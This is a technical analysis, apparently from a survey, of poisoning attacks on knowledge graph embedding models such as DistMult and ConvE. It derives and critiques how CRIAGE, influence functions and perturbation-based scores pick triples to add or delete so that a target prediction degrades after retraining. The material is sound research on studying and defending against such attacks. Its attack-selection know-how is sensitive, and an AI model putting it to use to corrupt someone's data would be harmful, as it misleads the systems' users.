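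The curvature H_o can change which edit lowers the score most. When H_o is the identity, z′ = (−1, 0) lowers the score by 0.61 and z′ = (0, −1) lowers it by 0.31. If the curvature along the first coordinate is 4 instead of 1, the first edit lowers the score by 0.17, while the second still lowers it by 0.31.

The estimated drop also depends on the length of z′, and the formula becomes unreliable when z′ is long. For z′ = (−3, 0), with H_o again the identity, it predicts a drop of 2.03, but the numerical solution gives only 1.16. The model initially assigns the added triple a very low probability, but that probability rises as e_o moves, so the triple's gradient shrinks. A search for the z′ with the largest estimated effect will therefore tend to select long vectors, where the estimate is least accurate.

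### The sign in the deletion formula

Deleting (s′, r′, o) removes the same term from the loss. The push changes sign, and so does the term's contribution to the curvature:

Δψ ≈ −(1 − φ) zᵀH_o⁻¹z′ / (1 − φ(1 − φ) z′ᵀH_o⁻¹z′)

Pezeshkpour and colleagues print a plus before φ(1 − φ) in their version, but a direct derivation gives a minus. H_o already includes the deleted triple's curvature, so deleting the triple subtracts it. Koh and Liang's derivation also gives a minus. They give the edited example an extra weight ε, which adds ε times the example's second derivative to the Hessian, and ε is negative for a deletion.

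Suppose the attacker deletes a triple with z′ = (1, 0), to which the model assigns a probability of 0.73, and H_o is again the identity. The formula with the minus predicts a drop of 0.33, and the printed formula, with the plus, predicts 0.22. The numerical solution is 0.34. The plus sign underestimates the effect of every deletion. It could also change the order of the candidates, since the error is larger for triples that contribute more curvature. In practice the difference is often small, because φ(1 − φ) is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.01 for a triple to which the model assigns 99% probability.

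### Influence functions

CRIAGE is closely related to the influence function, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to modern machine learning models. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples, and θ contains all the model's parameters. If the weight of one example x rises by a small ε, the optimal parameters move at a rate of −H⁻¹∇L(x), where H is the Hessian of the average loss over all the parameters. By the chain rule, the loss on a target changes at a rate of

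−∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Setting ε to −1/n estimates the effect of deleting x, and setting it to 1/n estimates the effect of adding it. The derivation uses an infinitesimal weight, but the example itself can be discrete, so the method avoids having to interpret a fractional triple.

The influence function accounts for changes in every vector in the model, whereas CRIAGE uses only the Hessian block for e_o. CRIAGE also estimates the change in the target's score instead of its loss. Candidates for a single target rank the same either way if the loss is that triple's own cross-entropy term, because a lower score always means a higher loss.

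CRIAGE is more exact than the influence function in one respect, because it includes the edited triple's own curvature, the φ(1 − φ) term. This curvature is negligible for an infinitesimal change in weight, but not always for a whole triple. Without it, the estimated drop would be 0.73 instead of 0.61 in the addition example, and 0.27 instead of 0.33 in the deletion example. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compares the influence function with a Newton step, which also includes this curvature. In one of its constructed examples, where the deleted points are all copies of one point, the influence function gives a smaller estimate than the Newton step, which is consistent with the deletion figures here.

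### The test on Nations and Kinship

The retraining test in which a candidate's own score had no predictive value also covered CRIAGE and the influence function. It used 10-dimensional embeddings of two datasets, Nations (14 entities, 56 relations and 1,592 training triples) and Kinship (104 entities, 26 relations and 4,006 training triples). For each of ten random targets, Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the deletion of each triple that shared the target's object and the addition of each of 200 random triples that shared it.

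The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation between each estimate and the measured change. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The estimate without the Hessian multiplies the two gradients directly, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction.

| Estimate | Nations, adding | Nations, deleting | Kinship, adding | Kinship, deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
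| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On Nations the Hessian accounts for nearly all of the accuracy, while on Kinship the raw gradients alone give a fair ranking. Replacing the full Hessian with the small block for e_o loses almost no accuracy on either graph. The difference between CRIAGE and the influence function is clearer in Kendall's τ, a stricter measure based on how many pairs of candidates are in the right order. For additions on Nations, τ is 0.84 for CRIAGE and 0.95 for the influence function.

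The high correlations for deletions suggest that either the printed plus sign hardly affects rankings on these graphs or the experiments used the correct formula.

### Cost

Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the full Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training points and p parameters. For DistMult with 10 coordinates, p is 700 on Nations and 1,300 on Kinship. Even so, Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran out of memory with influence functions on anything but very small graphs and vectors of at most 10 coordinates. In their timings on random subgraphs of Kinship, the influence function's running time grew quadratically with the number of entities, while CRIAGE's hardly changed. Even with 200 coordinates, CRIAGE's H_o has only 40,000 entries.

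An attacker can use influence functions on larger graphs by avoiding forming the Hessian explicitly. The formula needs one vector, H⁻¹∇L(target), which Koh and Liang approximate by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by the second derivatives of the loss on randomly sampled training examples. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. The attacker then reuses the resulting vector for every candidate, taking its dot product with each candidate's gradient.

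Bhardwaj and colleagues used this shortcut in their attribution study to select deletions for up to 100 DistMult targets. It took about 4,750 seconds on both WN18RR and FB15k-237, because it made the equivalent of a full pass through the training data for each target. CRIAGE took 2.2 seconds on WN18RR and 75 on FB15k-237. FB15k-237 has far fewer entities but many more triples per entity, so CRIAGE's running time seems to depend on the number of triples in the target's neighbourhood, not on the size of the graph.

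Gradient rollback, the method in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, needs no Hessian. During training, it records how much each triple changes the parameters and takes the accumulated changes as that triple's influence. It has to store these records for every training triple, and it cannot assess additions because a triple outside the training data has no record. In the same timing test, it took 30 seconds on WN18RR and 174 seconds on FB15k-237.

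### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that both training runs end where the gradient is zero, but training often stops earlier. Koh and Liang show that stopping early adds roughly the same shift to the estimated parameter change for every candidate, so it should not affect the ranking much. In their test on a small convolutional image classifier that had not converged, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, they started retraining from the already trained parameters and looked only at the 100 most influential training points.

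A KGE victim is usually retrained from random vectors, and the evidence for influence estimates is much less favourable in that setting. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with retraining on images of handwritten digits. For five neural networks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. For logistic regression, which has a single optimum, the estimates matched retraining well.

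Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to differences between what influence functions estimate and what retraining does. A network trained from scratch can settle at a different optimum, and retraining also changes the parameters by continuing unfinished training. The first-order expansion contributed much less. They found that influence functions instead closely track the effect of removing an example while otherwise keeping the network's predictions near their old values. They argue that this is good enough for many uses, including data poisoning. That argument is weaker for attacks on KGE models, because researchers judge these attacks by their effect on a model trained from scratch.

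The results on Nations and Kinship look more like those for logistic regression, possibly because these models have two to three training triples per parameter. DistMult with 200 coordinates instead has about 11 parameters per triple on FB15k-237 and 93 on WN18RR. These counts are crude because negative samples also constrain the vectors. But Bae and colleagues point out that models with more parameters than data have many optima, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point. The near-perfect correlations may therefore not hold on the larger graphs.

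The estimate requires H_o to be invertible, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues state that it is positive definite in practice. Each pair in the sum for H_o adds curvature in only one direction, so if an implementation uses only the recorded facts with object o, H_o is singular for any entity with fewer such facts than coordinates. An average entity in WN18RR appears in about 4 triples, while its vector has 200 coordinates. Negative samples add further directions, but with very small weights if the model confidently rejects them. Bhardwaj and colleagues encountered a singular Hessian when they tried CRIAGE on ConvE.

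A common remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian. This makes the matrix invertible but also pulls the estimate towards the old parameters, as if retraining penalized moving away from them. Bae and colleagues count this among the three main causes of the mismatch with retraining. A penalty on large vectors in the training loss has the same effect on H_o but doesn't cause this mismatch, because retraining includes the penalty too.

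The formula treats every vector except e_o as fixed. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, including the shifts in e_s and e_r would require third derivatives of the loss. Retraining can also move e_s′ and e_r′. If s′ appears in few facts, retraining can fit the false triple largely by moving e_s′, and e_o will move less than the formula predicts. The full influence function accounts for this, which may explain its small advantage on Nations.

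The same derivation works for edits that share the target's subject instead of its object, with e_s and e_o exchanged. For an edit (s, r′, o), which shares both, Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate the movements of e_s and e_o separately and add their effects. They also derive a version for TransE, in which the new triple pulls e_o towards the point e_s′ + e_r′. They did not test any of these variants.

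The formula estimates the effect of a single edit on an otherwise unchanged graph, and the effects of several edits do not add up. If the attacker adds two triples that both have z′ = (−1, 0), doubling the estimate for one triple gives a drop of 1.22. Putting both triples into the formula together gives 1.05, and the numerical solution is 1.00. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the first-order expansion rises sharply as more examples are deleted. This matters for the larger budgets that Zhang and colleagues allow, and for experiments that make one edit for each of 100 targets and then retrain once.

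**The form of the loss.** CRIAGE treats an addition as one new term in a binary cross-entropy loss. Under the training scheme of Dettmers and colleagues, this is correct for e_o only if the pair (s′, r′) is new to the graph. If the graph already contains another triple with that pair, training has been using (s′, r′, o) as a negative sample, and the addition changes its label from 0 to 1. The push on e_o is then the whole of z′, not (1 − φ)z′, and the curvature does not change. The estimate becomes

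Δψ ≈ zᵀH_o⁻¹z′

which gives a drop of 1.00 in the running example instead of 0.61. In this case the model's disbelief no longer affects the strength of the edit, and an attacker who uses the original formula undervalues false facts that the model already finds plausible.

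## Scoring candidate triples against a perturbed embedding

Zhang and colleagues choose edits without computing second derivatives. Their direct attack begins with the gradient step from the running example, which moves e_s from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.75). It then scores each candidate triple about s with both the original and the shifted vector, and ranks the candidates by comparing the two scores. Since every candidate is already a complete triple, the attacker never has to turn a vector back into a triple.

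### The direct attack

The attacker first computes the shift that lowers the target's score fastest:

ε* = −α · ∂ψ(s, r, o)/∂e_s

Here α is the step size. In the running example, the gradient is (1, 0.5), so α = 0.5 gives ε* = (−0.5, −0.25). The attacker can instead shift e_o in the same way.

Each candidate then receives what Zhang and colleagues call a perturbation benefit score. Write ψ(s, r′, o′) for the candidate's ordinary score and ψ*(s, r′, o′) for its score after e_s has moved by ε*. The candidates for deletion are the recorded facts with s as their subject, and their benefit score is

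η⁻ = ψ(s, r′, o′) − λ₁ ψ*(s, r′, o′)

The candidates for addition are the triples about s that the graph does not contain:

η⁺ = λ₂ ψ*(s, r′, o′) − λ₃ ψ(s, r′, o′)

The attacker sets the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ and makes the M edits with the highest benefit scores, where M is the budget.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the deletion formula. They argue that deleting a fact the model scores as plausible should have a large effect, because that fact has contributed a lot to the current position of e_s. But if the fact would still score as plausible after the shift, it supports the shift and the attacker should keep it. For additions, the attacker looks for false facts that fit the shifted vector better than they fit the original.

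If all the weights are 1, an absent triple whose coordinate-wise product of e_r′ and e_o′ is (−1, 0.5) scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 with the original e_s and −0.5 + 0.375 = −0.125 with the shifted one. The rise of 0.375 favours adding the triple. With the same weights, the score of a recorded triple whose product is (1, 1) falls from 2 to 1.25, and the fall of 0.75 favours deleting it.

### Gradient agreement

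DistMult's score is linear in e_s, so the product of e_r′ and e_o′ is also the gradient of the candidate's score with respect to e_s. Call this gradient g′, and call the target's gradient g_s. The change in the candidate's score is then exactly

ψ* − ψ = ε* · g′ = −α (g_s · g′)

With all weights at 1, η⁺ equals this change and η⁻ equals its negative. The attack therefore adds the triple whose gradient has the most negative dot product with the target's, and deletes the triple whose gradient has the most positive one. In the example, g_s · g′ is −0.75 for the absent triple and 1.5 for the recorded one, and multiplying their absolute values by 0.5 gives the same scores as before, 0.375 and 0.75. The step size scales every candidate's benefit score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

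The identity also justifies the attack better than the original argument, which treats a higher score at the shifted vector as a sign that training will move e_s there. Training on the absent triple would push e_s along (−1, 0.5), but the wanted shift is (−0.5, −0.25), so the second coordinate would move the wrong way. However, because the dot product is symmetric, moving e_s by 0.5 · (−1, 0.5) lowers the target's score from 1.5 to 1.125, and this drop of 0.375 equals the candidate's gain under the wanted shift. The benefit score therefore measures how far the target's score falls when e_s moves a step along the candidate's gradient, even though training never produces the wanted shift.

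In later work, Bhardwaj and colleagues selected edits directly by the similarity of loss gradients.

The identity is also exact for ComplEx and for RESCAL, an older multiplicative model that gives each relation a full matrix instead of a vector. In ConvE, the subject's vector passes through a neural network, so the identity is exact only when the attacker shifts e_o. The change is then −α z(s, r) · z(s′, r′). CRIAGE's estimate depends on the same dot product when the Hessian is the identity matrix.

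TransE behaves differently because its score is a negative distance. Suppose e_s = (0, 0) and e_o − e_r = (1, 0), so the target scores −1, and a step of 0.5 shifts e_s to (−0.5, 0). One candidate fits best when e_s is at (−1, 0), and another when it is at (−0.2, 0). Both pull e_s in the same direction with identical gradients. Yet the shift raises the first candidate's score by 0.5 and lowers the second's by 0.1, because it overshoots the second's best fit. The comparison therefore depends on how far a candidate would pull e_s, which the gradient alone does not show, and the step size can affect the ranking.

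Unequal weights change what the attack measures. The two formulas can be rewritten as

η⁻ = λ₁(ψ − ψ*) + (1 − λ₁)ψ

η⁺ = λ₂(ψ* − ψ) + (λ₂ − λ₃)ψ

If λ₁ differs from 1, or λ₂ from λ₃, the candidate's own score enters the ranking, and that score had no predictive value in the retraining test on Nations and Kinship. Zhang and colleagues do not report the weights or the step size they used. A small departure from equal weights can change the ranking. A recorded triple with gradient (2, −0.8) falls from 1.2 to 0.4 under the shift, so it ranks above the triple with gradient (1, 1) when λ₁ = 1 (0.80 to 0.75) but below it when λ₁ = 0.9 (0.84 to 0.875).

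### Where the benefit score can mislead

The benefit score ignores the curvature of the loss. In the running example, an absent triple with gradient (−1, 0) gets a benefit score of 0.50, and one with gradient (0, −1) gets 0.25. If the loss is four times as curved along the first coordinate as along the second, the influence formula reverses this order. The benefit score is also proportional to the length of the candidate's gradient, so triples whose relation and object have long vectors tend to get higher scores.

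The attack also does not account for how well the model already fits the candidate. As in the influence formula, deleting a triple to which the model gives a high probability φ removes only a weak pull, proportional to 1 − φ. This contradicts the argument that plausible facts contribute most. The recorded triple with gradient (1, 1) scores 2, so its probability is about 0.88. A recorded triple with gradient (1, −1) scores 0 and has a probability of 0.5. The attack ranks the first higher for deletion, by 0.75 to 0.25. If each gradient's agreement with the target is multiplied by 1 − φ, the second ranks higher, by 0.25 to 0.18.

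The factor 1 − φ drops out, as it does for CRIAGE, when the edit only changes the label of a triple that is scored in training with or without the edit. The unweighted benefit score is then correct without the factor.

Like CRIAGE, the benefit score holds the candidate's other vectors fixed. A rarely mentioned object therefore scores as high as a well-connected one with the same vector, although training could fit the false triple largely by moving the rare object's vector.

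Computing the shift requires the target triple and the learned vectors. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, consider this requirement unrealistic for many applications. In an online recommender system, for example, an attacker would not know in advance which user-item pairs the system will score. They also argue that an attack tailored to one model may fail on another and reveals more about that model than about the graph.

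### Sampling the candidates

There are few deletions to score because a WN18 entity is the subject of about 3.5 training triples on average. There are far more possible additions, about 737,000 on WN18 and 3.4 million on FB15k-237, so Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring only a random sample of them.

The original paper gives neither the sample size nor public code, so Bhardwaj and colleagues had to guess the size when they reimplemented the attack for their attribution study. They tried 20% and 5% of the candidates. In their relation-patterns paper, they used similar shares for most models but only 0.1% for ConvE, probably to save computing time. On WN18, selecting additions took 667 seconds for ConvE and 94 for DistMult.

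A 5% sample of the candidates has a 5% chance of containing the best one, and its top candidate will rank about 20th overall on average. With a 0.1% sample, the average is about 1,000th, which is still within the top 0.03% of 3.4 million candidates. Sampling therefore does serious harm only if a handful of candidates are much better than all the others.

In the attribution study, additions chosen by this attack did about as much damage as random ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that sampling is the likely cause, but their comparison of the two sample sizes gives this little support. Across eight combinations of model and graph, the larger sample did more damage in two cases, less in three and the same in three. The difference in MRR exceeded 0.02 only for TransE on WN18RR, where the larger sample lowered MRR to 0.81 and the smaller one to 0.86. If the benefit score reliably identified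 harmful additions, a sample four times as large should usually have produced more harmful ones, so the ranking may be a bigger problem than the sampling.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that a knowledge graph is hard to search by straightforward optimisation because it is discrete and complex. This drawback applies only partly to the direct attack, which uses optimisation only to find the embedding shift and then scores actual triples one by one.

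### The indirect attack

The indirect attack edits facts about a proxy entity up to K steps away from the target and relies on retraining to carry the effect to the target. Zhang and colleagues argue that a defender would struggle to catch such edits, because the number of facts to check grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even a defender who finds the false facts cannot tell which prediction they were meant to spoil.

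The attack starts from the same shift ε* of e_s. Suppose a recorded fact links s to a neighbour n through a relation q. The attacker looks for a shift δ of the neighbour's vector that makes this linking fact as favourable as possible to the wanted movement of e_s:

δ* = argmax [ ψ(e_s + ε*, e_q, e_n + δ) − ψ(e_s, e_q, e_n + δ) ]

where δ has a fixed length. On a longer path, the attacker repeats the calculation from each entity to the next until it reaches the proxy.

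For DistMult, the best δ points along the coordinate-wise product of ε* and e_q. Let e_q = (0.5, 1) and e_n = (1, 1). The product is (−0.25, −0.25), and scaling it to a length of 0.5 gives δ* of about (−0.35, −0.35). The wanted shift of e_s would lower the linking fact's score by 0.50 before the neighbour moves and by only 0.32 afterwards, so the linking fact still resists the shift, but less strongly.

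The attacker then scores edits to the proxy's facts with η⁻ or η⁺, using the shift calculated for the proxy, and subtracts a penalty for paths through entities with many facts. Zhang and colleagues derive this penalty from the training loss. The movement of one neighbour changes only a small part of the total force on an entity with many facts. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty to a weight times the logarithm of the sum of the average and maximum number of facts per entity on the path. They include the maximum because a single well-connected entity can block the whole path.

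Their experiments do not test this penalty. They set K = 1 throughout, so every proxy was a direct neighbour of the target entity, and the sum over the path in the printed formula is empty. Extending the sum by one term would add only the target entity's own fact count, which is the same for all paths starting there and so would not distinguish between them.

### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues attacked TransE, RESCAL and TransR, a variant of TransE that transforms the entity vectors with a relation-specific matrix before translating. All three models used 50-dimensional vectors. Each target received four deletions or eight additions on FB15k, and one deletion or six additions on WN18. They made the edits for all 100 targets at once before retraining. The table gives the MRR on the targets for the direct attack and for the same number of random edits.

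| Graph | Model | No attack | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k | TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k | RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| WN18 | TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18 | TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
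| WN18 | RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Chosen deletions clearly did more damage than random ones in every row. The effect is largest on WN18, where one deletion per target almost eliminated RESCAL's ability to predict the targets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to density, since an entity in WN18 has far fewer facts to support a prediction. WN18's inverse pairs may also contribute, but it is unclear how much. The printed definition of the deletion candidates covers only facts with the target entity as their subject. If s is the shifted entity, this excludes the inverse triple, in which s is the object.

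The evidence for additions is weaker. On FB15k, eight chosen additions lowered MRR by at most 0.03 more than eight random ones, and for TransE both lowered it equally. On WN18, the chosen additions lowered MRR by 0.09 to 0.19 more. Zhang and colleagues describe ranking the correct entity against every possible replacement and don't mention a filter, so part of the drop may come from added triples (s, r, o′) that just raise the rank of a competing entity, o′.

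Zhang and colleagues also varied the budget for TransE on WN18, up to eight additions or four deletions. The damage kept growing, but more and more slowly. They explain that the first edits are the most valuable and that later ones come from further down the ranking. There are also few triples to delete, since an average WN18 entity appears in only about seven training triples.

The indirect attack had much smaller effects despite larger budgets. Indirect deletions, 20 per target on FB15k and five on WN18, lowered MRR by 0.03 or 0.04 for every model. Indirect additions lowered it by 0.02 or 0.03 on FB15k, with 60 per target, and by between 0.02 and 0.10 on WN18, with 20 per target. Random indirect edits changed MRR by up to 0.05 in either direction, so a single drop of 0.03 is weak evidence of an effect. But the chosen edits left a lower MRR than the random ones in all twelve comparisons,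 which suggests the effect is real but small. The larger budgets also make the attack less stealthy. Attacking 100 facts on WN18 with 20 additions each requires up to 2,000 false triples, or about 1.4% of the training data.

Both attacks run quickly. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, and with sampling, the direct attack took an average of 0.13 seconds per target to choose deletions and 3.4 seconds to choose additions. The indirect attack took 1.2 seconds for deletions and 14 seconds for additions. Bhardwaj and colleagues also timed direct deletion when they compared the speed of CRIAGE and influence functions. It took 0.4 seconds on WN18RR and 0.3 seconds on FB15k-237, much less than CRIAGE.

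## Decoding an optimised vector into a triple

Zhang and colleagues score a sample of real triples and keep the best. To choose a triple to add, Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead start by searching for the subject-relation vector that would lower the target's score most, whether or not any pair in the graph has that vector. They then use a neural network to convert the vector into a subject and a relation. They call this attack CRIAGE-Add.

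### The search and the inverter network

An added triple (s′, r′, o) enters the influence formula only through its vector z′ = z(s′, r′). The attacker can therefore ignore s′ and r′ for the moment and treat z′ as d free numbers. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the predicted fall in the target's score with respect to z′ and moves z′ a short way along it.

In the running example, z = (1, 0.5), e_o = (1, 1) and H_o is the identity matrix. A search starting at z′ = (0, 0) first moves along (−0.5, −0.25), directly away from z. After that, the gradient also has a component along −e_o, because the factor 1 − φ in the formula is larger for triples that the model scores as less plausible.

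Pezeshkpour and colleagues train an inverter network to turn the resulting vector back into a pair. The network is built like an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an input into a vector and a decoder reconstructs the input from that vector. Here the encoder is the KGE model's calculation of z(s, r). The model's learned vectors stay fixed, and only the decoder is trained to recover s and r from z(s, r).

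The decoder for DistMult passes the vector through one linear layer and then through two parallel ones. One of these scores every entity and the other scores every relation, and the attacker takes the highest-scoring entity and relation. The decoder for ConvE has the same design but starts with a deconvolution layer, which roughly reverses a convolution. Each combination of model and graph needs its own decoder.

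Because the decoder picks the subject and the relation separately, it can combine the subject of one pair with the relation of another. Suppose entity a has the vector (−1, 1) and relation p has (1, −0.5), while entity b has (1, −1) and relation q has (−1, 0.5). The pairs (a, p) and (b, q) both have z′ = (−1, −0.5), which is exactly −z and would suit the attacker well. But this vector does not distinguish a from b or p from q, so the decoder could return a with q. That pair has z′ = (1, 0.5), and according to the influence formula, adding it would raise the target's score by 0.19. The attacker could catch such an error with little computation by putting the decoded pair's z′ back into the formula. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not mention doing so.

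Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) had used a similar approach on image and text classifiers in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*; Sameer Singh co-wrote both papers. They train a generator that turns random vectors into realistic images or sentences, and an inverter that finds the vector for a given image or sentence. They sample vectors near this vector, generate a new image or sentence from each, and widen the search until one changes the classifier's output. In one example, "The man is walking his dog" becomes "The man is walking by the dog", and the classifier no longer labels it as contradicting a sentence about a man grilling.

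The earlier paper uses "inverter" for a model that turns data into vectors, while CRIAGE uses it for one that turns vectors into data. The earlier method also has two safeguards that the description of CRIAGE-Add lacks. It looks for the successful vector closest to that of a real example, and it tests every decoded candidate on the classifier. CRIAGE-Add decodes only once, at the end of the search.

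### How accurate the decoder is

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the decoders on the subject-relation pairs of the test triples. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each decoder returned the correct subject, the correct relation, and both.

| Graph | Model | Subject | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | DistMult | 93.4 | 91.3 | 89.5 |
| WN18 | ConvE | 96.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
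| YAGO3-10 | DistMult | 97.2 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| YAGO3-10 | ConvE | 98.1 | 99.6 | 98.0 |

The decoder for DistMult gets the relation wrong in almost 9% of cases on WN18, which is surprising for a dataset with only 18 relations. Inverse relations may partly explain this. DistMult ignores the order of subject and object, so (cat, hypernym, feline) and (feline, hyponym, cat) push the vectors for hypernym and hyponym in the same direction, and the two should end up nearly identical. In that case, z(s, r) would hardly distinguish the relations, but confusing them would also make little difference to the attack.

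A more serious problem is that the test used the vectors of real pairs, while the search produces vectors that belong to no pair. YAGO3-10 has about 4.5 million subject-relation pairs. If their vectors pointed in random directions in a 200-dimensional space, a rough calculation suggests that the closest one would still be about 70 degrees from a given vector. Learned vectors form clusters, so the actual angle may be quite different. But the decoder may well have to choose among pairs that all match the optimised vector poorly, and the accuracy figures don't measure how well it does so.

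The test pairs also come from true facts, so each subject fits its relation, as a person fits "was born in". An attack may need pairs that fit less well. The test covers at most 5,000 of YAGO3-10's 4.5 million subject-relation pairs, and nearly all of the others would make no sense.

### An objective without a maximum

The search also has no natural stopping point. In the running example, let z′ = −k·z, so the added triple's vector points directly away from z and k sets its length. The table compares the fall in the target's score that the CRIAGE formula predicts with the fall found by solving the retraining problem numerically, again assuming that the old loss is exactly quadratic in e_o. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not discuss this case; the figures come from putting z′ = −k·z into their formula.

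| k | Predicted fall | Numerical solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 1.70 |

The prediction grows without bound as k increases. Once z′ is long, the model gives the added triple a probability close to zero, so the factor 1 − φ and the denominator of the formula are both close to 1. That leaves the dot product of z and z′, which grows by 1.25 each time k increases by 1. The prediction also grows without bound for any other target with a positive score, as long as H_o is positive definite.

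The real effect levels off because, as with any long z′, the model starts to score the false triple as true as e_o moves, which weakens the push on e_o. Here the false triple's score is −k times the target's, so this happens once the target's score is slightly below zero.

Suppose the search stops at k = 4, where z′ = (−4, −2), and the only real pairs available to the attacker have the vectors (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The nearest is (−1, 0), for which the formula predicts a fall of 0.61, about an eighth of the apparent fall of 4.75 at the optimised vector.

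Limiting the length of z′ would prevent the runaway growth, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not state a limit. They mention tuning a "regularization parameter" along with the learning rate of the gradient-based method. This parameter could control a penalty on long vectors in the search or the usual penalty in training the KGE model. If the search includes a penalty of μ‖z′‖², the best k in the example is roughly 1/(2μ) when μ is small. Stopping the search after a fixed number of steps would also limit the length. With either method, the length of z′ would depend on a setting the experimenter chooses and not on which triples would do the most damage.

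Excessive length may not affect the choice of pair much. In the example, (−1, 0) is the nearest pair for all four values of k. The DistMult decoder consists of linear layers, so doubling a long vector roughly doubles all its output scores and barely changes their order. The direction of z′ matters more for decoding than its length. But the inflated prediction would be a problem for anyone who used it to compare two attacks.

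The search can also move towards vectors that ConvE cannot produce. On their conference poster, Pezeshkpour and colleagues write ConvE's score with a non-linear function as the last step before the dot product with e_o. In the original design by Dettmers and colleagues, this function is a ReLU, so no coordinate of z(s, r) can be negative, and the dot product of z and z′ is never negative. If H_o were the identity, adding any triple of the form (s′, r′, o) would therefore raise the target's score or leave it unchanged. An unrestricted search would still move towards −z and give a large estimated fall in the score.

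With a realistic H_o, additions can still lower the score, but only indirectly. Suppose H_o has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so the old facts mainly fix the sum of e_o's two coordinates. Adding a triple with z′ = (0, 1) raises the second coordinate, and the old facts then pull the first one down. Since z = (1, 0.5) gives the first coordinate more weight, the target's score falls by about 0.14. An attacker would therefore depend on an accurate Hessian much more against ConvE than against DistMult.

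### The attacks on YAGO3-10 and WN18

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared CRIAGE-Add with two baselines. The random attack adds a random false triple that shares the target's object. The "opposite" attack skips the optimisation and gives −z(s, r) to the decoder. When H_o is the identity, this is close to what CRIAGE-Add would do if z′ were limited to the length of z, so comparing the two attacks shows how much the influence formula and the search contribute beyond reversing the target's vector.

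They also tested two variants. Instead of trying to change the target's score, CRIAGE-FT takes the false triple (s, r, o₂) that the model ranks just behind the target and looks for an addition (s′, r′, o₂) that raises the false triple's score. For each target, CRIAGE-Best uses whichever of CRIAGE-Add and CRIAGE-FT has the larger estimated effect.

The attacks targeted all 5,000 test triples of each graph, and also a set of 100 "uncertain" triples, which the model ranked first by the narrowest margins. The table shows Hits@1 before the attack and how far it fell after retraining, both in percentage points.

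| Model | Graph | Targets | Before | Random | Opposite | Add | FT | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | YAGO3-10 | All | 37.0 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| DistMult | WN18 | All | 93.1 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| ConvE | YAGO3-10 | All | 41.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| ConvE | WN18 | All | 93.3 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 14.2 |
| DistMult | YAGO3-10 | Uncertain | 100 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 42.0 | 49.5 | 50.7 |
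| DistMult | WN18 | Uncertain | 100 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 18.8 | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| ConvE | YAGO3-10 | Uncertain | 100 | 17.0 | 18.1 | 38.5 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| ConvE | WN18 | Uncertain | 100 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

The falls of 50.7 and 27.3 points highlighted in the paper's introduction apply only to the uncertain triples. Across all test triples, CRIAGE-Best lowered DistMult's Hits@1 by 10.1 points on YAGO3-10 and 15.2 on WN18. Even random additions lowered scores on the uncertain triples by 9.6 to 17 points.

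CRIAGE-Add did more damage than both baselines in every row, but often not by much. On the full WN18 test set, it did only about one point more damage than the opposite attack for either model. It lowered ConvE's Hits@1 on the uncertain WN18 triples by 12.4 points, compared with 10.3 for random additions, a difference of about two triples. The clearest evidence that the optimisation helps comes from the uncertain YAGO3-10 triples, where CRIAGE-Add did more than twice as much damage as the opposite attack. Bhardwaj and colleagues later found that CRIAGE's additions against DistMult worked no better than random ones.

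CRIAGE-FT reduced Hits@1 more than CRIAGE-Add in all eight rows. According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the score of a false fact is easier to change because no recorded evidence supports it. Hits@1 also suits this variant, since a single rival ranked above the target is enough to lose the point. In one row, CRIAGE-FT reduced MRR less than CRIAGE-Add did. On the full YAGO3-10 test set, it left DistMult with an MRR of 0.387, compared with 0.379 for CRIAGE-Add.

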